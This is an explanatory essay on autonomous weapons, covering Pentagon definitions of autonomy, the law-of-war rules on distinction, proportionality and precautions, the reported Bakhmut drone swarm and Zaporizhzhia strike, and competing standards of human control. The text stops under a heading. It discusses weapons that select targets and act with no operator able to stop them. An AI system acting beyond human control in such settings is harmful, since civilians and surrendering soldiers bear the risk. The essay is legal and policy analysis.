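# Responsible AI requirements for autonomous military systems and why they grow with autonomy

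## Degrees of autonomy and the principles of responsible military AI

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, including missiles that home in on enemy radars and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Early versions were simple and tightly constrained, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) makes longer and more open-ended deployments possible, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). "Responsible AI" is the usual name for the principles and procedures meant to keep such technology lawful, reliable, understandable, stoppable and under human responsibility. The United States Department of Defense adopted a set of principles in 2020, followed by NATO and Singapore in 2021 and the United Kingdom in 2022. These principles supplement international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of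 war, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight.

Autonomous weapons have already killed people. The opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) dates what was probably the first case to 2024, when a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. In July 2026 a Russian drone flying with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

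### The steps of an attack

Military planners describe an attack as a series of steps called the "kill chain". A common version has six, each carried out by a person or a machine: find (detect an object), fix (work out what and where it is), track (keep it in view), target (select it for attack), engage (attack it) and assess (check the result).

A machine can take over any or all of these steps. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore prefer to speak of autonomy in particular functions rather than of autonomous vehicles. Even within the finding step, separate programs may gather sensor data, assess them, and flag objects classed as hostile. Lundgren and Wood are far less concerned about software that tracks a target a human has already identified than about software that finds the target and leaves the human to track it, because a mistake in finding can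 make the wrong person a target.

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) write in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy by the research institute CNA, that the American military wants to move from fixed chains to "webs" that draw on whatever sensors and weapons are available. A commander may then learn only at the last moment which components took part in an attack and how much autonomy each had.

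Decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for a human to approve, work in the early steps of the chain. They are not autonomous weapons. Stumborg and colleagues base this distinction on human approval. As long as nothing happens without it, the human is making the decision with advice from the software.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous

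The most widely quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons solely by who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. "Fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, provided crews use them so that, as far as possible, only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

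Whether a weapon is being used semi-autonomously depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The Pentagon means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, rather than a general class of target or a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular column of tanks is therefore using it semi-autonomously, while one who sends it against any tank of a given model in a given valley is letting the weapon select the target.

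An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after activation. The category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can watch an engagement and halt it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A stop button that no operator could press before the warhead detonates would not meet this condition.

Academic writers more often talk about a human "in", "on" or "out of" the decision loop. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, matches "in the loop" roughly with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" most closely with operator-supervised ones. "Out of the loop" then describes an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. In the Pentagon's usage, a supervised weapon still counts as an autonomous weapon because it needs no further input to fire, so "on the loop" can mislead by suggesting something short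 of autonomy.

The American definitions may change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days. In November Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 wording. The definition of lethal autonomous weapons agreed in Geneva in 2026 largely matches that wording.

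### What a weapon can do and how its crew uses it

A weapon's engineering alone does not determine its category, as four systems that Just Security discusses show. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, so crews reportedly run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, says a human operator carries out its strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report on Libya described Kargu-2 attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without a data link, and some analysts concluded that the drone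 had acted autonomously. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without operator involvement.

Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in the choice to let it act alone. Lundgren and Wood instead judge autonomy by the weapon's design and intended function. In their view, an armed drone that can attack by itself is still an autonomous weapon when its crew sends it on a reconnaissance flight, because the crew may switch it to "reconnaissance and strike" mid-flight. Similarly, under the directive, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes goes through the approval process for autonomous weapons.

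If only an order or a software setting separates two modes, a force under pressure can quickly change the mode long after testing has ended. Outsiders also have difficulty telling which mode a crew used. For example, STM disputes some analysts' view that the Kargu-2 acted autonomously in Libya.

### Why autonomy is not a single scale

The Pentagon's broad definition covers radar-hunting missiles, missile interceptors and drone swarms. Lundgren and Wood note that landmines would fit it too, though the directive excludes them by name. Narrower definitions also have drawbacks. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that the ministry could truthfully say it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Lundgren and Wood think that definition served a political aim. They would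 keep the broad definition as a base and add a statement of the other properties that matter for each weapon.

The type of target matters. Vehicles, ships and missiles have distinctive features that sensors can match, and some carry no people. Machines can generally recognise equipment more reliably than they can tell whether a person is a combatant, so a weapon aimed at people raises a harder technical problem and a more serious moral one. Mobility also matters, because a gun fixed to a ship mostly defends the ship, while a roaming drone can search for targets to attack.

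The setting also matters. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. There, a soldier may have to infer from behaviour and context whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos also claims that AI cannot in principle make such inferences. He bases this on argument and experience rather than tests, but the difference between the settings does not depend on it.

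A commander approves a mission based on what is known at launch, and that knowledge becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon ranges. The directive therefore requires weapons to complete engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must break off or request new instructions. The number of engagements also matters, because a swarm or a platform with a full magazine can repeat the same mistake many times on a single approval, while a single-use munition can make only one.

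Perhaps the sharpest dividing line is whether a system keeps learning while in use. Most military AI learns during development, and its makers then stop it from learning further. A weapon that kept modifying its own programming in the field would differ from the version that was tested, and Lundgren and Wood expect that its use would probably be illegal for that reason. They still object to making such learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, because that condemns the whole class before any argument is made.

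Stumborg and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to list everything relevant to handing a decision to a machine. They read almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, along with military targeting doctrine and material on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and extracted 4,641 separate concerns. They removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy does not create, and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on. That left 565 "risk elements" (559 in the summary form at the front of the study), each phrased as a question, usually yes-or-no, that an engineer or a commander could answer. They then grouped related questions into 13 "dimensions of autonomous decision-making".

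The degree of autonomy is only one of the 13 dimensions, and it concerns whether a commander can raise or lower autonomy as the tolerance for risk changes. Three dimensions describe the mission: whether autonomy brings enough military advantage over an ordinary weapon to justify its risks, whether protected people or objects will be present, and how long and how far the system will range. Command and control covers keeping control of the machine, regaining it after a loss, and shutting down a system that does not behave as intended. Human-machine teaming covers the division of work between person and software. Training and a vocabulary shared by designers and operators are two further dimensions, which determine whether the people involved understand the system. Another three are testing, a log of how the system was built, and a log of what it did in operation. Continuity of legal accountability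 means that, at every moment, each component has a human who understands it and is answerable for authorising its use. The last dimension, civil and natural rights, mostly concerns bias in software that does not itself apply force.

Stumborg and colleagues infer from the existence of 13 dimensions that human judgement and human control, even together, cannot deal with all the risks. The number is weak evidence, since it depends on how the team grouped its questions. The contents of the dimensions are better evidence, because they include things an attentive operator does not produce, such as test records and audit logs. The team also had good reason not to rank its questions. Whether a system can recognise an act of surrender came up in only two of the documents, although it matters greatly to anyone trying to surrender.

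### The Pentagon's five principles

AI in American weapons of every category must also conform to five ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020 and the directive repeats. *Responsible* means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. *Equitable* means that they take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. *Traceable* means that the relevant people understand the technology adequately and that its methods, data sources and design documents are open to audit. *Reliable* means that a system has explicit, well-defined uses and that its owners test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. *Governable* means that a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that its operators can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended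 ways.

Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares the American principles with their counterparts elsewhere and finds that none are legally binding, though some go further than international humanitarian law (IHL). For example, a system prone to friendly-fire incidents would not violate IHL, but it would fail to meet the principle of governability.

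The principles are vague, so a contractor can promise a "traceable" product without committing to anything specific. Stumborg and colleagues propose turning their questions into contract terms, so that "Can the system recognise a Red Cross or Red Crescent?" becomes a requirement that it shall recognise them, with payment depending on the result. They admit that budgets will not cover every item and that commanders will have to accept some of the risks.

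The five principles are the same for every category of weapon, but meeting them takes more work as the operator has less control. A drone under a pilot's direct control may need little more than a dependable radio link and an abort command to be governable. If a drone flies without a link, its designers have to anticipate before launch every circumstance in which it should abort, and build in a way to detect each one.

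### Four jobs that a human does

That difference is the basis for the claim that requirements should grow with autonomy. A human who takes part at the moment of attack checks that the target is what it seems to be, judges what harm the attack would do to civilians, can stop the attack, and can answer for the result. The law of war requires much of this work regardless of who or what does it. Without a human at that moment, designers have to provide for each job in advance by building the ability into the machine, or an institution has to do so through testing, limits on where and when the weapon may operate, approval and record-keeping. On this view, each step away from human involvement adds requirements because it removes the human from another of these jobs.

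The Zaporizhzhia strike illustrates the gap. By Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, the Russian operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The drone had no link to its operators, so they could not see the civilians or call it off. They had also chosen a category of target rather than a victim, which makes it hard to say who intended the deaths.

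A human presence does not guarantee that the right target is hit either, as Ramos, who argues for keeping a human involved, shows from his own experience. In Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers and his machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts supported their reports. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Several people had checked the target and still got it wrong, but responsibility remained clear because Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He also thinks that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. Any substitute for a human therefore has to match how people actually perform under fire, rather than a standard of perfection.

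One weakness of the claim is that the four jobs do not matter equally everywhere. Over open ocean there may be no civilians to consider, and an unsupervised weapon there could pose less danger than a closely supervised one in a town. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that more autonomy generally, but not always, brings more risk. If danger is what matters, the degree of autonomy is an indirect and sometimes poor measure of it.

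### One munition, three modes

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and destroys itself. Suppose one is used against armoured vehicles and its crew can run it in three modes. In the first, the operator picks each target from live video. In the second, the veto mode, the munition selects a vehicle and the operator has a short time to call off the attack. In the third, the no-contact mode, the crew sets an area, a time limit and a class of vehicle before launch and has no further contact with the munition. All three modes use the same airframe, camera, recognition software and warhead.

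| | Operator picks each target | Operator can veto | No operator contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, unsupervised |
| Place of the human | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| Check on the target | Operator, from live video | Software, then the operator if time allows | Software alone |
| Judgement of civilian harm | Operator and commander, up to the moment of attack | Commander beforehand, then the operator if time allows | Commander, before launch |
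| Power to stop the attack | Operator | Operator, while the link holds | Only software rules fixed before launch |
| Answering for the result | Operator and commander | Commander and supervising operator, in disputed shares | Commander who ordered the launch, if anyone |

The modes are less distinct in the field than the columns suggest. If jamming cuts the link to a munition in veto mode, the munition is in effect flying without contact, unless it is designed to abandon the attack when the link drops. Even the mode in which the operator picks the targets becomes uncertain when the operator picks a group instead of a single vehicle. In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The operator selected a specific group, but it no longer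 exists as a group, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

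## What the law of war requires before each attack

When a munition flies without contact, its commander has to complete all the legal assessments for an attack before launch. Most of the requirements for those assessments come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Articles 48 to 57 contain the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty, but customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still requires them to take precautions. States disagree about how far that duty goes, as an Israeli military speaker noted in a talk for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021).

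The Protocol applies these rules to every "attack", meaning an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. There is little doubt about when an attack with a rifle begins, but an attack with a munition that circles for hours before it picks a target might begin at launch or only when the sensors find a match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that each engagement is a separate attack and begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation. States took a similar approach in 1996, when they attached several duties to laying a landmine. Other lawyers draw the boundaries of an attack differently. On the ICRC's reading, a commander must be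 satisfied at activation that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for every reasonably foreseeable change.

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to perform it, and thinks machines may one day do it at least as well as people. The article's wording offers some support for both views. It assigns some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests people, but does not specify who must cancel an unlawful attack. If a machine could do the whole analysis at the moment of the strike, the hours since launch would matter much less. Until one can, the commander must still do the same work, even under Jensen's reading.

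### Distinction

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so whoever plans, orders or carries out an attack has to judge whether the person or object is a lawful target. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection once they surrender, fall into enemy hands or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

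These judgements depend on intentions as well as appearances. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base, which would look the same on camera whatever the motive. The thief remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts if the weapons are meant to help the enemy.

Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A hotel that is a lawful target while it houses troops can therefore become protected again when they leave.

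A commander who launches an autonomous weapon hours before the strike does not know which vehicle it will hit, but can assess its target profile, the set of shapes, heat patterns, radar signals or movements that triggers an attack. The legal question is then whether everything likely to match that profile where and while the weapon operates will be a lawful target.

The presumption in favour of civilians is also hard to turn into software. Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, defends existing law as adequate in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argues that doubt bars an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. He suggests that software could estimate the likelihood that a target is lawful, lowering the estimate if the sensors detect a child and raising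 it if the person fires a weapon. For each mission, operators would set the minimum likelihood required for an attack, because the law tolerates more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet sector. He concedes that measuring doubt precisely would be very difficult. The minimum also reflects conditions at launch, and a sector can become quiet while the munition is still in the air.

### Proportionality

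Article 51 prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it may be expected to cause would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander who approves the attack must estimate the harm and the advantage and compare them, although they share no common unit. The judgment depends on what the attacker reasonably expects beforehand. Schmitt explains that if an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike causes fifteen, the attack is lawful provided that five would not have been excessive.

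To estimate civilian harm, a commander needs to know who is near the target, how far the blast reaches and what the surrounding buildings are made of. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to critical infrastructure. The military advantage depends on what the target is doing for the enemy at the time. In Schmitt's examples, a command post is worth more early in a war than when its army is close to defeat, and a tank firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far behind the front.

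Both estimates become less reliable after launch. Schmitt expects software to estimate civilian harm reasonably well, since armed forces already do this with a largely computational method. In 2013 he thought it unlikely that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage. He therefore proposes that a human decide beforehand how much civilian harm destroying a tank could justify, and set that limit very conservatively. The software may then raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank is heading towards the front or away from it.

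This keeps a human judgement in the process, but the judgement concerns a typical tank rather than the one in front of the camera. The software can also adjust only for what its sensors detect. If the two sides agree a ceasefire an hour after launch, destroying the tank no longer brings any legitimate advantage, but a munition without a communications link will not receive that information.

According to the ICRC, when a weapon strikes several times, each strike must normally be proportionate by itself, whatever the success of the whole mission. Commanders may consider the advantage of several strikes together only when the strikes form part of a single, finite attack, such as destroying radars to disable an air-defence system.

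### Precautions in attack

Article 57 turns these judgements into duties for the attacker. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Planners must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

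The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to a weapon without a communications link, because nothing that happens after launch can become apparent to its commander. The ICRC's position is that this does not reduce the commander's obligations. It says commanders must keep gathering information up to launch and, where feasible, during the attack, so instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. It also says they may not use the choice of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. A built-in self-deactivation device does not automatically satisfy the duty to cancel.

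Schmitt takes a similar position, although he opposes new restrictions. He thinks the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would probably achieve the same objective with less civilian harm and without significant risk to its operator. He also thinks a force must first send a reconnaissance drone if this would measurably improve identification, unless the drone would face too much danger or would be more useful elsewhere.

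The loitering munition with three modes shows how demanding this rule can be. Its crew can bring a human back into the attack without finding another weapon, because the munition also has a mode in which the operator picks each target. As long as the radio link works and civilians may be present, a commander needs a good reason to choose the no-contact mode. Heavy jamming might be one, but saving an operator's time probably would not.

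### Effects that can be anticipated and limited

Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The negotiating text before states in Geneva in August 2026 applies this rule to autonomous weapons by prohibiting their use where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that provision.

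To anticipate the effects, a commander has to understand what the sensors measure, what the target profile covers, and how darkness, weather or enemy decoys could change the result. To limit them, the commander has to use the weapon only in conditions where that understanding holds. The ICRC compares using a weapon without such understanding to blind firing. It considers weapons that keep learning after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, because their behavior can be described only in probabilities.

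That last reason goes too far, since probabilities also describe where artillery shells land. Gunners are allowed to fire because testing has established how widely the shells scatter, and they can compare that scatter with the distance to the nearest civilians. A swarm could meet the same standard, but only if testing in comparable conditions had shown that its error rates were stable.

### How risk grows with time, area and type of target

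A judgement made at launch can quickly become unreliable. In an invented example, a crew sends the loitering munition in no-contact mode to search an area of open country for armoured vehicles. Reconnaissance has just confirmed that no civilian vehicles are there. Past observation suggests that they enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours, or 0.1 an hour.

If we divide a flight of *t* hours into *n* very short intervals, the chance that a vehicle enters during any one of them is about 0.1*t*/*n*, so the chance that none enters during the whole flight is (1 − 0.1*t*/*n*)ⁿ. This approaches exp(−0.1*t*) as the intervals become shorter. The chance that no vehicle enters is therefore about 99% after five minutes, 55% after six hours and 41% after nine hours. The Harpy NG, a model of Israel's radar-hunting drone, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source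 that Jensen quotes.

If the rate at which vehicles enter is proportional to the size of the search area, quadrupling the area raises the rate to 0.4 an hour.

| Time since launch | Chance that no civilian vehicle has entered: original area | Chance that no civilian vehicle has entered: four times the area |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 67% |
| 6 hours | 55% | 9% |

The chance that the munition mistakenly attacks a civilian vehicle entering the area depends largely on the target profile. Suppose the munition detects every vehicle that enters and would attack 1% of civilian vehicles when searching for tanks, but 50% when searching for ordinary trucks that soldiers have taken over. Over six hours in the original area, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is then about 0.6% with the tank profile and 26% with the truck profile, assuming the munition does not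 run out of warheads or find a real target first.

Limits on time, area and target type therefore reduce the same risk and can partly replace one another. A long search for tanks may be safer than a short search for trucks. A commander who wanted 99% confidence that the area was still empty would need a time limit of about six minutes if vehicles entered at a rate of 0.1 an hour, or 36 seconds if they entered at one an hour. In a busy area, no useful time limit would be short enough, and safety would depend almost entirely on the munition's ability to tell vehicles apart.

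The calculation assumes that vehicles arrive independently, at a constant rate that the commander knows. In war, all of these assumptions often fail. Families fleeing an attack travel in convoys, and they may take a road that was empty all week. The legal test is what the commander could reasonably foresee, and the law sets no acceptable percentage. A commander who expects an evacuation therefore cannot rely on last week's traffic.

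### The two limits that the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the duration, area and number of strikes, and to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. It also wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The Geneva text of August 2026 contained neither the ban nor the restriction.

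The case for banning autonomous anti-personnel weapons is that a person's legal status can change quickly and is hard to recognize. There is no agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to fire. A wounded soldier might lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical help. Since the commander cannot know at launch who will trigger the weapon, and a general profile is unlikely to cover all these signals, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations.

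A swarm makes the problem worse, because many weapons that cannot recognise surrender, searching the same ground, can be expected to kill people who have already given up. Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The ICRC concludes that using such swarms may violate this rule, depending on the circumstances.

A drone that detects a person and dives at them makes that individual the object of attack, and Article 41 forbids this if the attacker should have recognised that the person was surrendering or incapacitated. Artillery shells can also kill the wounded, but artillery crews normally aim at a position that someone has judged to be a military objective at that time. A drone that attacks an occupied trench as a position is more like artillery, although the ICRC's proposed wording would also cover that drone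 if the presence of people triggered it.

The limit to objects that are military by nature exists for a similar reason. A tank remains a military vehicle throughout a weapon's flight, but in an example from the ICRC, a civilian bus that temporarily carried soldiers returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus still matches the target profile, so an attack that seemed lawful at launch kills passengers. The limit would also have ruled out the Zaporizhzhia mission, because propane tanks at a petrol station are ordinarily civilian objects and become military objectives only in particular circumstances.

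This limit would protect supply trucks and pickups fitted with guns from autonomous attack, and so favour forces that rely on civilian vehicles. Schmitt raises the related concern that treating a weapon as unlawful because enemies can disguise themselves would encourage more disguise. The advantage to forces using civilian vehicles is limited, however, because an opponent could still attack the vehicles with a weapon whose operator selects the target.

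### Schmitt's case for existing law

Schmitt was replying to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, which called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons in 2012. He accused it of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles, for example, were lawful against troops in open desert during the 1990–91 Gulf War but unlawful when Iraq fired them at cities. By the same logic, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants has lawful uses where there are no civilians. His examples are an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert and attacks by warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Such a weapon would still need limits on its area or flight time to keep it from straying.

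Schmitt also doubted that human involvement protects people as much as critics assume. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. He argued that if autonomous weapons turned out to be more accurate in some situations, a complete ban would leave civilians in greater danger.

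These arguments work against a complete ban but are much weaker against the ICRC's narrower proposals. Tanks and warships are military by nature, and Schmitt's examples place them in the desert and on the high seas, where there are no civilians. The ICRC would allow both attacks if the weapons were predictable and met its other limits. Their disagreement is over autonomous attacks on soldiers in places without civilians. There, a weapon cannot mistake a civilian for a soldier, but it could still attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, a risk Schmitt's examples do not address.

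The two sides also disagree about when to write new rules. Schmitt thought it premature to ban weapons that, as he put it, had not left the drawing board. He noted that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers was the only modern case of states banning a weapon before anyone used it, and that states had given up little by agreeing to it. The ICRC treats the same ban as a model because it prevented the harm before any army depended on the weapon. Autonomous weapons now exist, but that does not settle whether existing law can deal with them. The ICRC accepts that existing law already imposes strict constraints, but it wants explicit limits, partly because states disagree about what those constraints are.

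### The drone swarm near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 was the kind of attack on which the two positions differ. The public accounts come from an interview that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave to *New Scientist*, published on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeated the story with the caution "if true". The broad facts are plausible, but they rest on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who sells the technology.

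According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the ten quadcopters flew to the front in what Kokhanovskyy, whose company ran the test, called "Terminator Mode". They had no data link and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The company has not repeated the test, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Ukraine prohibits its drones from choosing human targets autonomously in the final stage of an attack, but officials at a press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with manufacturers.

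The drones were limited to a geographical area, since Kokhanovskyy spoke of killing everything in a "particular area", and their batteries would have kept the flight short. If the Ukrainians had good reason to believe that the area contained only Russian soldiers and military equipment, the attack could satisfy Schmitt's test for distinction, even though the drones could not tell soldiers from civilians. None of these accounts mentions what the Ukrainians knew about civilians, how large the area was or how long the search could last. If civilians might have been there, an instruction to destroy everything would have made the attack indiscriminate on either view.

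An army truck at the front is probably a lawful target, but one evacuating the last residents is not. A drone set to attack everything would hit both.

Precautions are a weak point even under existing law. The later inspection suggests that piloted drones could reach the area. If they could also have reached it before the attack, the attackers had a feasible way to verify the targets, and perhaps to strike them with a human-controlled weapon. Jamming or a shortage of pilots at the time might explain why they did neither. The state of the technology was another reason for caution. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes both armies struggling to bring machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025, and reports faults in the automatic lock-on of Russia's Lancet-3.

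Surrender is the more serious problem. If the drones attacked everything they saw, they would have killed a soldier who had raised his hands or was already lying wounded. Nobody was watching, and no video shows what the two soldiers were doing when they died. Sending ten such drones on the understanding that everyone in the area would die comes close to fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. A court would still need to know how many people the attackers expected to find there and whether any of those people had a realistic chance to surrender.

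The ICRC's proposed ban would have prohibited the test simply because the drones were looking for people. To judge the attack under existing law, an investigator would need the drones' settings, the reconnaissance reports and the commander's reasons, most of which only the Ukrainian side could provide. Schmitt's position therefore depends on armed forces keeping those records and being willing to disclose them.

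## How much human control is enough

The people who ran the Bakhmut test chose the area and the moment of launch, but after that they could neither see what the drones were doing nor stop them. Whether those choices amounted to human control depends on the standard. IHL requires many judgements before an attack but does not specify how much control a human must keep while a weapon carries it out. Campaigners, governments and scholars have proposed competing standards, which differ most over weapons that nobody supervises.

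### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted the law to require such control over each attack. The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could support it without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was or what "meaningful" meant.

The word "meaningful" at least excludes a purely formal role. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack without controlling any of them. To explain what more is needed, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons against it, and if the process was their own. The paper treats a weapon as part of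 the process through which its users act, and derives two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If a commander would not want to strike when children are near the target, the system tracks that reason only if it would hold back whenever children were there. A good record does not prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a munition that had learned to recognise tanks by the churned mud around them could do well on a test range and then attack a tractor surrounded by similar mud.

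Tracing requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one designer or user who understood what it could do and that others might rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must understand both. In a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

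They concluded that the weapons of 2018 could not track the reasoning that IHL requires, so one that attacked without supervision in an unstructured setting would fail the test. But they rejected the view that a human must decide shortly before each attack. Control can work at a distance and in advance if the commander really understands the weapon, but they doubted that official targeting procedures could guarantee this. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

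They accept the odd consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander knows what it will do. Control in this sense makes it possible to attribute a crime to someone but does not prevent the crime. A standard of control therefore has to supplement, not replace, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

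### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States objects that the idea of meaningful human control is subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon's design must instead leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The American standard requires "appropriate" human "judgment" rather than "meaningful" human "control". The change from "control" to "judgment" matters more than the change from "meaningful" to "appropriate", which is hardly more precise. A commander can finish judging before launch, while control suggests a power that continues afterwards. The standard varies with the context and does not require constant control, so it can allow a weapon that nobody supervises. The directive also requires that the weapon be easy for trained operators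 to understand, give clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements help a person decide whether to launch, but a munition flying without a communications link cannot send feedback to anyone.

The wording sets no minimum, so its strictness depends on the officials who apply it. Negotiators in Geneva have combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also sets no minimum.

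### Meaningful human command

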